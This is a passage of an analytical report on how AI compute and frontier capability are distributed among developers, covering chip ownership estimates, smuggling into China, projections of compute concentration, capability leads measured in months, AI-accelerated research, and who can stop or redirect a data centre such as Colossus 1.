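Epoch AI currently estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Its earlier estimate was about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The difference between the estimates probably comes from a correction, not new purchases. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips had also been counted under unidentified owners, which inflated the world total by around 5%. Subtracting 1 million from a total of 21 million raises a 68% share to 71%.

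The table compares the chips companies owned with those their frontier laboratories used. The ownership column includes all chips sold, about 20 million H100e, while the usage column includes only chips that were running. The figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the hyperscalers' 71% minus the shares of Google and Meta.

| Company | Owned (million H100e) | Used by its frontier laboratory (million H100e) |
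|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 6.9 | unknown |
| Google | about 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Chinese companies together | just over 1 | unknown |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | none |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.2 |

CoreWeave is the largest of the newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. SpaceX's laboratory, SpaceXAI, used slightly more chips than SpaceX owned because it also rented some.

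Nobody has broken down the remaining compute by company. It amounts to roughly 3 million H100e, about a sixth of the world's total. Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies own most of it. It also includes the chips in many of the projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Governments promote these projects to strengthen their countries' AI, but companies generally own the chips.

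Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the largest American hyperscalers. This is probably too low, because it leaves out chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including these chips would raise the Chinese share to about 9%, or between about 7% and 14% across that range.

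The smuggling estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. These alleged cases total almost 300,000 H100e, mostly from two schemes, and Epoch AI scales this up by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. The estimate's range is wide mainly because the true detection rate could be 10% or 80%. The second approach multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles. Its median is about 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the first.

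Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, generally legally, and the ownership figures count those chips as the cloud company's. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI customers. The figures therefore understate how much compute Chinese developers can use, though nobody has published a good estimate of the difference. Neither smuggling nor renting seems likely to close the gap of over 13 million H100e with the American hyperscalers.

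In a newer tracker of chip locations, Epoch AI estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is close to the hyperscalers' 71% by coincidence, since hyperscalers have data centres abroad and many other companies own chips in the United States.

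### Who was using them

The evidence on chip use differs by developer. OpenAI's use is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix that Nvidia was selling each year, which gives about 900 H100e per megawatt, or a total of 1.74 million. If the disclosed capacity also covers cooling and other loads in the building, the total falls to just over 1 million. But a separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, gives 1.64 million, which makes the higher total more believable.

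The main figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. By the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, and Anthropic was renting many more chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

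Google discloses much less about how it divides its chips. Its finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025, but it is unclear whether this means half the power, half the money or half the computing speed. The cloud half includes chips that Anthropic and others rent, but also the chips that run Google's Gemini models for business customers. The other half includes research at Google DeepMind and Gemini for consumers, along with advertising, translation and other products. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half count as DeepMind's:

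3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 3.42 million H100e is the part of Google's fleet that was running. DeepMind's share of it is 46% by this calculation, but it could be anything from a third to two-thirds. If Google raised that share from 46% to 67%, DeepMind would gain about 700,000 H100e without Google buying any chips. Outsiders would see at most a faint hint of this in Google's accounts, and the ownership figures wouldn't change, even though anyone looking for a political warning sign would want to know about it.

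How Meta divides its chips is even less certain. Its recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, need a lot of compute and earn a lot of money. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half of the running chips, with a range of 33% to 80%, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy". Meta's leaders promised the laboratory far more compute during 2025, so its share may have changed a lot since.

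Together the five developers used 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e that were running, and Epoch AI concludes that they probably had less than half. Assuming the six-month installation delay considered earlier, their share would be 51%, but a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.

Some of the other 10 million H100e can be accounted for fairly easily. Google and Meta were running about 2.7 million that their own laboratories did not use, though Google rented part of this to Anthropic. Chinese companies had about a million more. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI leaves this out of OpenAI's figure because OpenAI doesn't pay for those chips and probably doesn't control them. Anthropic's figure includes the equivalent compute because Anthropic does pay for it,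 so the two figures are not quite comparable.

The remainder probably goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown. This is a serious gap politically, because it matters whether thousands of unrelated businesses or a few security agencies own the chips.

All these figures also use a chip's peak speed to measure its usefulness. An AI agent often has to wait for data to move between memory and processor or between chips, so a chip with better memory can do more work than another with the same peak speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for this. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. An owner with mostly new chips could therefore run more AI agents than its share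 of H100e suggests.

### What changed in 2026

The ownership figures stop at December 2025. If compute keeps growing 2.6 times a year, more than half of the AI compute that exists in December 2026 will have been sold after the figures end. Company disclosures give some idea of who has been buying and renting, but they were written for investors and leave out much of the information outsiders would need to calculate shares.

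Anthropic's compute spending has grown fastest among the developers whose spending is known. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

SpaceX's two Colossus sites have a capacity of about 1 GW, according to its May 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, of which its $1.25 billion-a-month Colossus deal with Anthropic took up at least 280,000. Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else, has also agreed to rent from SpaceX, a much smaller owner. It will pay $920 million a month from October for another 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e.

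Cloud companies often don't name their customers in filings. CoreWeave's two largest customers brought in 45% and 20% of its revenue in early 2026, and Epoch AI inferred that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia says that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

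Public figures on capital spending are a poor guide to chip ownership. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. None of them discloses how much went to AI chips, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Amazon and Microsoft each spent more than Google in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that Google owned the most compute because of its TPUs.

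Contracts give a longer-term picture but are even less reliable. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists the deals that developers had disclosed in gigawatts by 1 October 2026, which total about 29 GW for OpenAI and 13 GW for Anthropic. OpenAI's total is fifteen times what it was using at the end of 2025. Most of the figures are upper limits, and OpenAI's largest deals include a letter of intent with Nvidia for 10 GW. Contracts can also far exceed current use. Meta signed $40 billion of cloud contracts in October 2025, but by Epoch AI's median estimate it was renting only about 91,000 H100e at the end of the year.

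### Counting clusters, and the public sector's decline

Epoch AI's list of large data centres records the owner and the user of each site separately, which neither the ownership tracker nor the user tracker does. The list covers only a minority of the world's compute, and its entries for earlier dates may show a site's current user. For example, Anthropic appears as the user of Colossus 1 in entries for 2024 and early 2025, long before it rented the site.

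Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) also counts clusters, but it covers only a small part of the computing power Nvidia has sold. All the working Nvidia chips in the index come to less than 1 million H100e, while Nvidia had sold more than 13 million by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the index included 460,904 working chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. SpaceX's Colossus 1 had 200,000 of them, or 43%. This overstates SpaceX's share of the world's Hopper chips, because SpaceX announces its clusters and the hyperscalers mostly don't.

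The index is better at showing what may be coming. For Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, it counted about 100,000 chips in operation, 309,000 that operators were installing and 1.66 million that they had only announced. The announced projects include up to 600,000 chips for Humain in Saudi Arabia and part of a national programme of 260,000 in South Korea. Ownership could become somewhat less American if governments and their partners build these clusters, but an announcement is weak evidence that they will.

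Lists of clusters also make governments' share look larger than it is, because operators of national supercomputers publish exact counts, while companies often publish nothing about their private fleets. Even in such data, the public sector's share has fallen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that, when they began operating, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. Companies' share of the total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the public sector's share fell below 20%. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, with more than 50 times Summit's performance.

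The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is about right. If private systems are harder to find, the public share is probably even lower than they report. The gap between company and public systems was also widening. The performance of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and that of public ones by a factor of 1.9.

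Because of the decline, a president or general who wants a large AI workforce can no longer get one just by giving orders to a national laboratory, and would have to buy, rent or seize compute from companies. But a parliament, court or public university that wants to check what powerful AI systems are doing also has to get its compute from those companies.

### Two developers with 80%

The projection described earlier, in which OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20% of the world's compute to about 80% in five years, needs only one assumption about growth. Epoch AI supposes that the two quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did up to 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

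share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

This gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The 20% is slightly high, because the median estimates for the end of 2025 give 18%.

Compute held by everyone except the two developers would also grow for most of this period. If the world total starts at 16 million H100e, their share of it would rise from about 13 million to about 610 million H100e, nearly fifty times as much, and would begin to fall only in the last few months. For years, most companies and governments could have more compute than ever while falling much further behind the two developers.

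The result depends heavily on how much faster the two developers' compute grows than the world's. If their annual growth factor were 10% larger than the world's, their share would reach 32% after five years. If it were 50% larger, their share would reach 80% in less than three and a half years.

The newest figures suggest a gap at least as large as the one Epoch assumed. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the two developers' combined compute grew 3.5-fold a year, a rate between the recent growth rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending, their share would rise from 20% to 80% in a little over four years. However, compute may not grow at the same rate as spending. Chips deliver about 30% more performance per dollar each year, which would make the developers' compute grow faster than their spending, but rental prices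 also rose by about 30% in early 2026.

The formula must eventually fail, because after 5.6 years it gives the two developers more compute than the whole world has. Long before then, they would be taking most of the chips produced and could grow little faster than production. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. A chip shortage would not necessarily reduce the two developers' share, though, because they might outbid everyone else for the slowly growing supply.

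The two developers' ability to outbid others depends on their revenue and on lenders. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they may have to borrow more or slow their spending. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to it. Lenders were willing to lend against revenue that did not yet exist. If they stopped, the two developers' growth could slow very quickly.

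The present owners could also refuse to give up their chips. If Google had kept half of its compute for its own use, Meta had kept all of its compute, and Chinese companies had not rented theirs to American rivals, about 29% of the world's compute would have been unavailable to OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. That would have left them at most 71%, and long contracts already commit much of that to other customers. To reach 80%, the two developers would need those owners' shares to shrink, or would have to persuade competitors to rent them chips, as Anthropic has done with SpaceX.

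## How many developers reach the frontier, and how far ahead is the leader?

A developer with a growing share of the world's chips may still have worse models than a rival with fewer chips, so analysts also have to look at the models to find out whether anyone is pulling away. They count the developers that do very large training runs, estimate each one's share of the compute in those runs, and measure how many months the best developer is ahead. The figures on training runs became much harder to trust in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its recent models had used less compute than outsiders thought.

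### Developers above a compute line

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. To count frontier developers, they estimate this total for each published model and count the organisations with at least one model above a chosen threshold. A common threshold, also used in some American laws, is 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model above it in Epoch AI's database was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, or between 10 and 80 depending on investment.

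A count above a fixed compute threshold mostly shows that training runs are getting bigger. The number of developers above 10²⁶ FLOP could keep rising even if one company's runs were a hundred times larger than anyone else's. Epoch AI avoids this problem by also counting models that used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. The historical median is three such models a year. The central projection is 11 in 2030, but it rests on a weak trend, and several of those models may come from one developer.

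Anthropic made its disclosure on 4 December 2026, in co-founder Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and in posts by co-founder Sam McCandlish. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. Counting only models above 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore leave out a leading developer's best models, or include them only because their training compute was overestimated.

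Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from outside, replied to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that exceeded the line. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 models and now considers a quarter of that figure. Part of the correction concerns the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce quite different FLOP totals.

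A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is also small for the leading developers. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At an assumed 30% of peak speed, the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 hours. A tenth of them could complete more than twenty such runs in a year. An organisation with 20,000 H100e would need a little over three months for one. Many organisations therefore have enough compute for a run of this size, but very few have models that compete with the best, so something other than the final run must be limiting the others.

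### Why shares of training compute are unreliable

Each developer's share of frontier training compute would measure concentration better than a count of developers, but developers mostly keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. Even in 2023, Epoch AI had estimates of training compute for only 44 of the year's 70 notable models. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's information would put the company at some disadvantage to its competitors.

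An error in one developer's compute estimate changes every developer's estimated share. Suppose outsiders believe that three developers each used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a third of the total. If one actually used a quarter of its estimated compute, its share is 11% and the others have 44% each. Correcting the estimate raises the HHI from 3,333 to 4,074, even though no developer's actual compute use has changed.

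The leading developer could also have a low share of compute if it trains models more efficiently. McCandlish believes that Anthropic is more efficient at training than its peers, though it doesn't have their data. A larger model may also fail to lead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed in early 2025, partly because a smaller Anthropic model seemed better at programming. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 ended that pattern.

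Training-run share also leaves out most of the compute that goes into making a model. Developers run many experiments before they settle on a method, and they use existing models to produce training data for new ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research because of uses like these. But Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. A small final run can thus depend on a very large amount of research compute, which a rival capable of the same run might not have.

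### From scores to months

The capability lead is the most direct of these measures because it compares what the models can do. But models take different tests, and each test stops separating the best models once they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests. It uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of every test and the ability of every AI model together, so two models can be compared even if they have few tests in common. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the index.

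Dividing a lead in points by the rate at which the best score has been rising gives the lead in months. In Epoch AI's index data, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 eleven months later, so the frontier rose by about one point a month. Gemini 3 Pro was two points above OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which makes Google's lead about two months. But Epoch AI's ranges for the two scores, 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini and 149.0 to 157.0 for GPT-5.2, overlap so much that OpenAI may have been ahead.

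METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a different scale, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer trend at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, roughly twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from the same month. That is a lead of about four months on the newer trend, or seven on the older one. By then METR was also running out of tasks hard enough for the best models, so the longest horizons are the least certain.

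The newest comparison uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. 机器之心 reports scores of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that Anthropic's scores rose by 15.5 points a year until late 2025 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards. If the scale has not changed since, the three-point gap equals about 2.3 months of progress at the older rate and 1.3 months at the newer one.

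| Measure | Date | Ahead | Behind | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | GPT-5.2, 152.0 | about 2 months |
| METR's time horizon | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours | GPT-5.3 Codex, 6 hours | 4 to 7 months |
| Anthropic's index | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 179.4 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 176.4 | 1 to 2 months |

The last row probably favors Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public versions. Google is missing from that row but can't be far behind. Its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, according to *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These results fit Cotra's view that three leading developers are only months apart, and no company holds a clear and lasting lead among released models.

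None of these scales measures how much better one model is than another in absolute terms. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure lacks equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth anywhere on a thermometer, but a point on an AI index may be a trivial improvement at one level and a very important one at another. Measuring a lead in months avoids this problem because it only requires knowing when the rival reached the same level, but it doesn't show what the leader can do in the meantime.

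### Models missing from the rankings

Public rankings can only include models that outsiders have tested or whose results the developer has published. In its projection of large training runs, Epoch AI assumed that the public would generally know about the largest models of any period. That assumption was reasonable in 2025 but looks much less safe now.

Kaplan's article included three models that Anthropic had not released, which scored 175.8 (August 2026), 181.8 (September) and 186.3 (November) on Anthropic's index. The September model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still the company's best public model in December. The November model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a wider gap than the one between Fable 5.2 and its OpenAI rival.

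A ranking of public models can't show whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in November, or by how much. Anthropic's model that month was 9.9 points ahead of OpenAI's best public one, which is about four months even at the faster rate. That comparison is unfair, because OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model at the time, and Anthropic had no index score for it. Anthropic might have been four months ahead, level with OpenAI, or behind it.

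Rankings can also include models that have not been released. Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside Google could use Gemini 4 Carbon when it topped the Artificial Analysis index. Whether an unreleased model appears depends on whether its developer wants the publicity, and a company trying to hide a decisive advantage would not want it. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell the models they use internally would also make the rankings more complete.

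OpenAI and Anthropic have recently started to publish pretraining loss, another measure that covers unreleased models. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November. He admitted that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures.

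Losses can't be compared directly between companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's index are close, at 127 and 130. Loss also doesn't reflect the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much worse index score (137 against 149). Loss could be used to detect that one company's newest model is unusually strong, but it can't yet be used to establish which company is ahead.

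Outside evaluators with special access can learn more, though they may learn it late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Still, a warning that reaches the public almost four months later is of limited use if the leader is only a few months ahead.

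### What a three-month lead is worth

A simple formula shows how Cotra's lead of a few months could widen in capability without getting any longer. Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the time horizon, doubles every D months, and that a rival reaches each level L months after the leader. The leader has gone through L/D doublings in the meantime, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L / D)

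The table applies this to a three-month lead.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

These figures are based on a constant doubling time over the three months. If the doubling time was instead four months during the first month, two during the second and one during the third, the leader has gone through 1.75 doublings and is about 3.4 times ahead. The capability gap therefore opens after a delay, which gives outsiders a little time to notice. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long also does not give its owner eight times the political power, and nobody knows how large the lead must be before a rival's AI stops being an adequate defence.

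Cotra says that the outcome depends heavily on how abruptly AI research speeds up, and that the danger is greatest around the time AI becomes as good as people at that research. The best evidence of how close AI is to that point comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

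Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate of improvement, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, a three-month lead equals 5.7 months of progress at the old rate. If the doubling time was four months before and shortened in proportion, the advantage from a three-month lead rises from 1.7 times to about 2.7 times.

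The estimate could be well off in either direction. METR's result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised in passing tests than other developers' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

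Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures by April. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, but that capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much. A large acceleration in one measure may therefore reflect only a modest acceleration in what the models can do.

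The cause of the acceleration matters for Cotra's argument as well as the speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. If AI is responsible, the developer with the best AI may also improve fastest, and its lead as measured in months could grow too. Each year, a developer working at twice the old pace would gain the equivalent of six months of progress at the old pace on a rival working at one and a half times that pace.

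One objection is that improvements get harder to find, so research could slow down again even with much more AI labour. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines a version of this objection, in which some new methods help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. Part of the apparent software progress then comes from growth in compute, and progress from software alone would be slower than the record suggests. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress over a few months, during which the size of their runs changes little. That depends on a guess about the companies' internal practice, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

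Rivals can also copy the leader by hiring its staff, studying its products or working out from its results which approach succeeded. Makers of open-weight models already follow some months behind. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, since it justified its redactions to METR by saying the information could speed up other developers. Copying would limit the lead as long as useful knowledge leaks faster than the leader produces more. It would work less well against a company that kept its best models and methods to itself, which is the case that worries Cotra most.

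Bottlenecks could hold back the leader too. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in early 2026 that AI made research engineering about 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic. Faster engineers may still have to wait for experiments, and a company's chips limit how many it can run at once. If compute becomes the main limit, the developer with the most of it could overtake the one with the best model. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the possibility of bottlenecks offers little reassurance in the short run.

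The acceleration METR has found so far is too small to make a three-month lead decisive. A much shorter doubling time could make it decisive, and the public would find that change hard to detect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early indicator of sudden gains. They add that developers can track this effect far better than outsiders can, but have commercial reasons not to share what they find.

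### What could leave fewer leaders

The cost of research might drive some developers out. In Epoch AI's central projection, the cluster for the largest training run costs $200 billion in 2030. But higher costs don't necessarily mean fewer competitors. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, but investment also funds enough other developers that 56 models a year come near the frontier. In the pessimistic one, investment stalls at $30 billion, and only one or two developers sustain even that level. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that these projections put too much weight on single runs, and that the total research budget is the more serious barrier.

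Anthropic's finances show how large that barrier has become. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* reports that the company had $134 billion in cash when it filed to go public in October 2026. That would pay for more than three years of compute at the nearly $10 billion a quarter it was spending, but less than five quarters if spending kept quadrupling every year and the company had no new income. Newcomers would struggle to raise that much, and even the current leaders depend on continued enthusiasm from investors and customers.

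If that enthusiasm disappeared, the number of leaders could fall quickly. Wheeler warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a crash if regulators don't act first. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to fall back on, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and would still owe money for it. A hyperscaler could then buy a frontier developer that was one of its largest customers, and would own both the chips and the model. A crash might also help some newcomers by making chips and staff cheaper, but they would need money when few people were lending.

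A coordinated slowdown is more disputed. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic has said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) quotes critics who say that slowing the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up.

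A leader that waits gives its rivals time to catch up, so it isn't obvious why a limit would help the leader. If a company three months ahead stopped for six weeks while the others continued, its lead would halve, and with a doubling time of two months, its advantage would fall from 2.8 times to 1.7 times. The critics have a stronger case if the rules also stop the followers, or if the leaders can keep improving in ways the limit doesn't cover. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic already has thousands of training environments for that, which a smaller company would have to build or buy.

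The slowdown's effect on the leading developers therefore depends on its design. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that developers use to make models more capable, with auditors verifying how the compute is used. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. Developers could use the freed compute for safety research or to serve customers. Serving customers would let the present leaders keep earning money from their models, so the cap could slow AI progress and still strengthen their market position.

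Cotra also sees a conflict in the opposite policy, keeping several companies at the same level. This would prevent any of them from dominating, but a close race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. A slowdown that covers everyone equally would ease the race without changing the order. It would also make a lead measured in months misleading. If the doubling time went from two months to four, a rival 2.8 times behind would go from three months behind to six, although the leader's advantage had not grown.

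## Who can redirect or shut off the compute?

The estimates so far assign each chip to either its owner or its user, but in practice neither fully controls it. The owner may have promised the chip to a tenant, the tenant may lose it on three months' notice, and a court may overrule them both. Political power depends on operational control, which is the practical ability to decide what a cluster of chips computes, or to stop it, whoever owns the hardware. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) includes the ability to observe the system in its definition of operational control, which matters because nobody can stop a dangerous computation without knowing about it.

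### Everyone with a hold on Colossus 1

SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful example because much about it is public. Anthropic rented the entire site in May 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) gives its size as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

| Party | At Colossus 1 | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and cloud operator | SpaceX | Reassign the chips when the lease allows; cut the power or network at any time; measure use |
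| Lender or part-owner | Unclear | Take over the site or chips after a default |
| Tenant and model developer | Anthropic | Decide what the chips compute; stop its own work |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Refuse new chips, repairs and software support |
| Host state | United States and Tennessee | Inspect or close the site by legal order; refuse permits |
| Operator's home state | United States | Give SpaceX orders, including about any sites abroad |

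Almost everyone in the table can stop the computation, but very few can redirect it. Running a frontier model requires chips, electricity, skilled staff and the model's weights, so removing any one of these stops it. If the government sent police to Memphis, they could halt Anthropic's work there in an afternoon, but they could not run Claude on the seized chips without the weights and people who know how to use them. Someone who wants to take power with AI therefore needs the cooperation of more parties than someone who wants to prevent it. This is reassuring only if the parties who could stop the computation are independent of one another and find out about the attempt in time.

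A cloud operator can see how busy the chips are and how much power and data they use, but it usually can't tell whether a tenant is answering customers or designing a weapon. Some researchers want operators to keep records and check developers' commitments on behalf of governments. SpaceX would be an awkward choice for this at Colossus 1 because it competes with its tenant, Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to hide its work from SpaceX.

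Nvidia's power is mostly over the future supply of chips. It stated in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors, so it could deny Anthropic the next generation of chips much more easily than it could disable the ones in Memphis.

The host state can also interrupt AI compute for reasons unrelated to AI. 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* describes a July 2026 lawsuit that asked a court to shut down the gas turbines powering Colossus 2 because SpaceX allegedly lacked the required permits. Such an order could also have affected Anthropic, which rents part of the site.

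### What the lease allows

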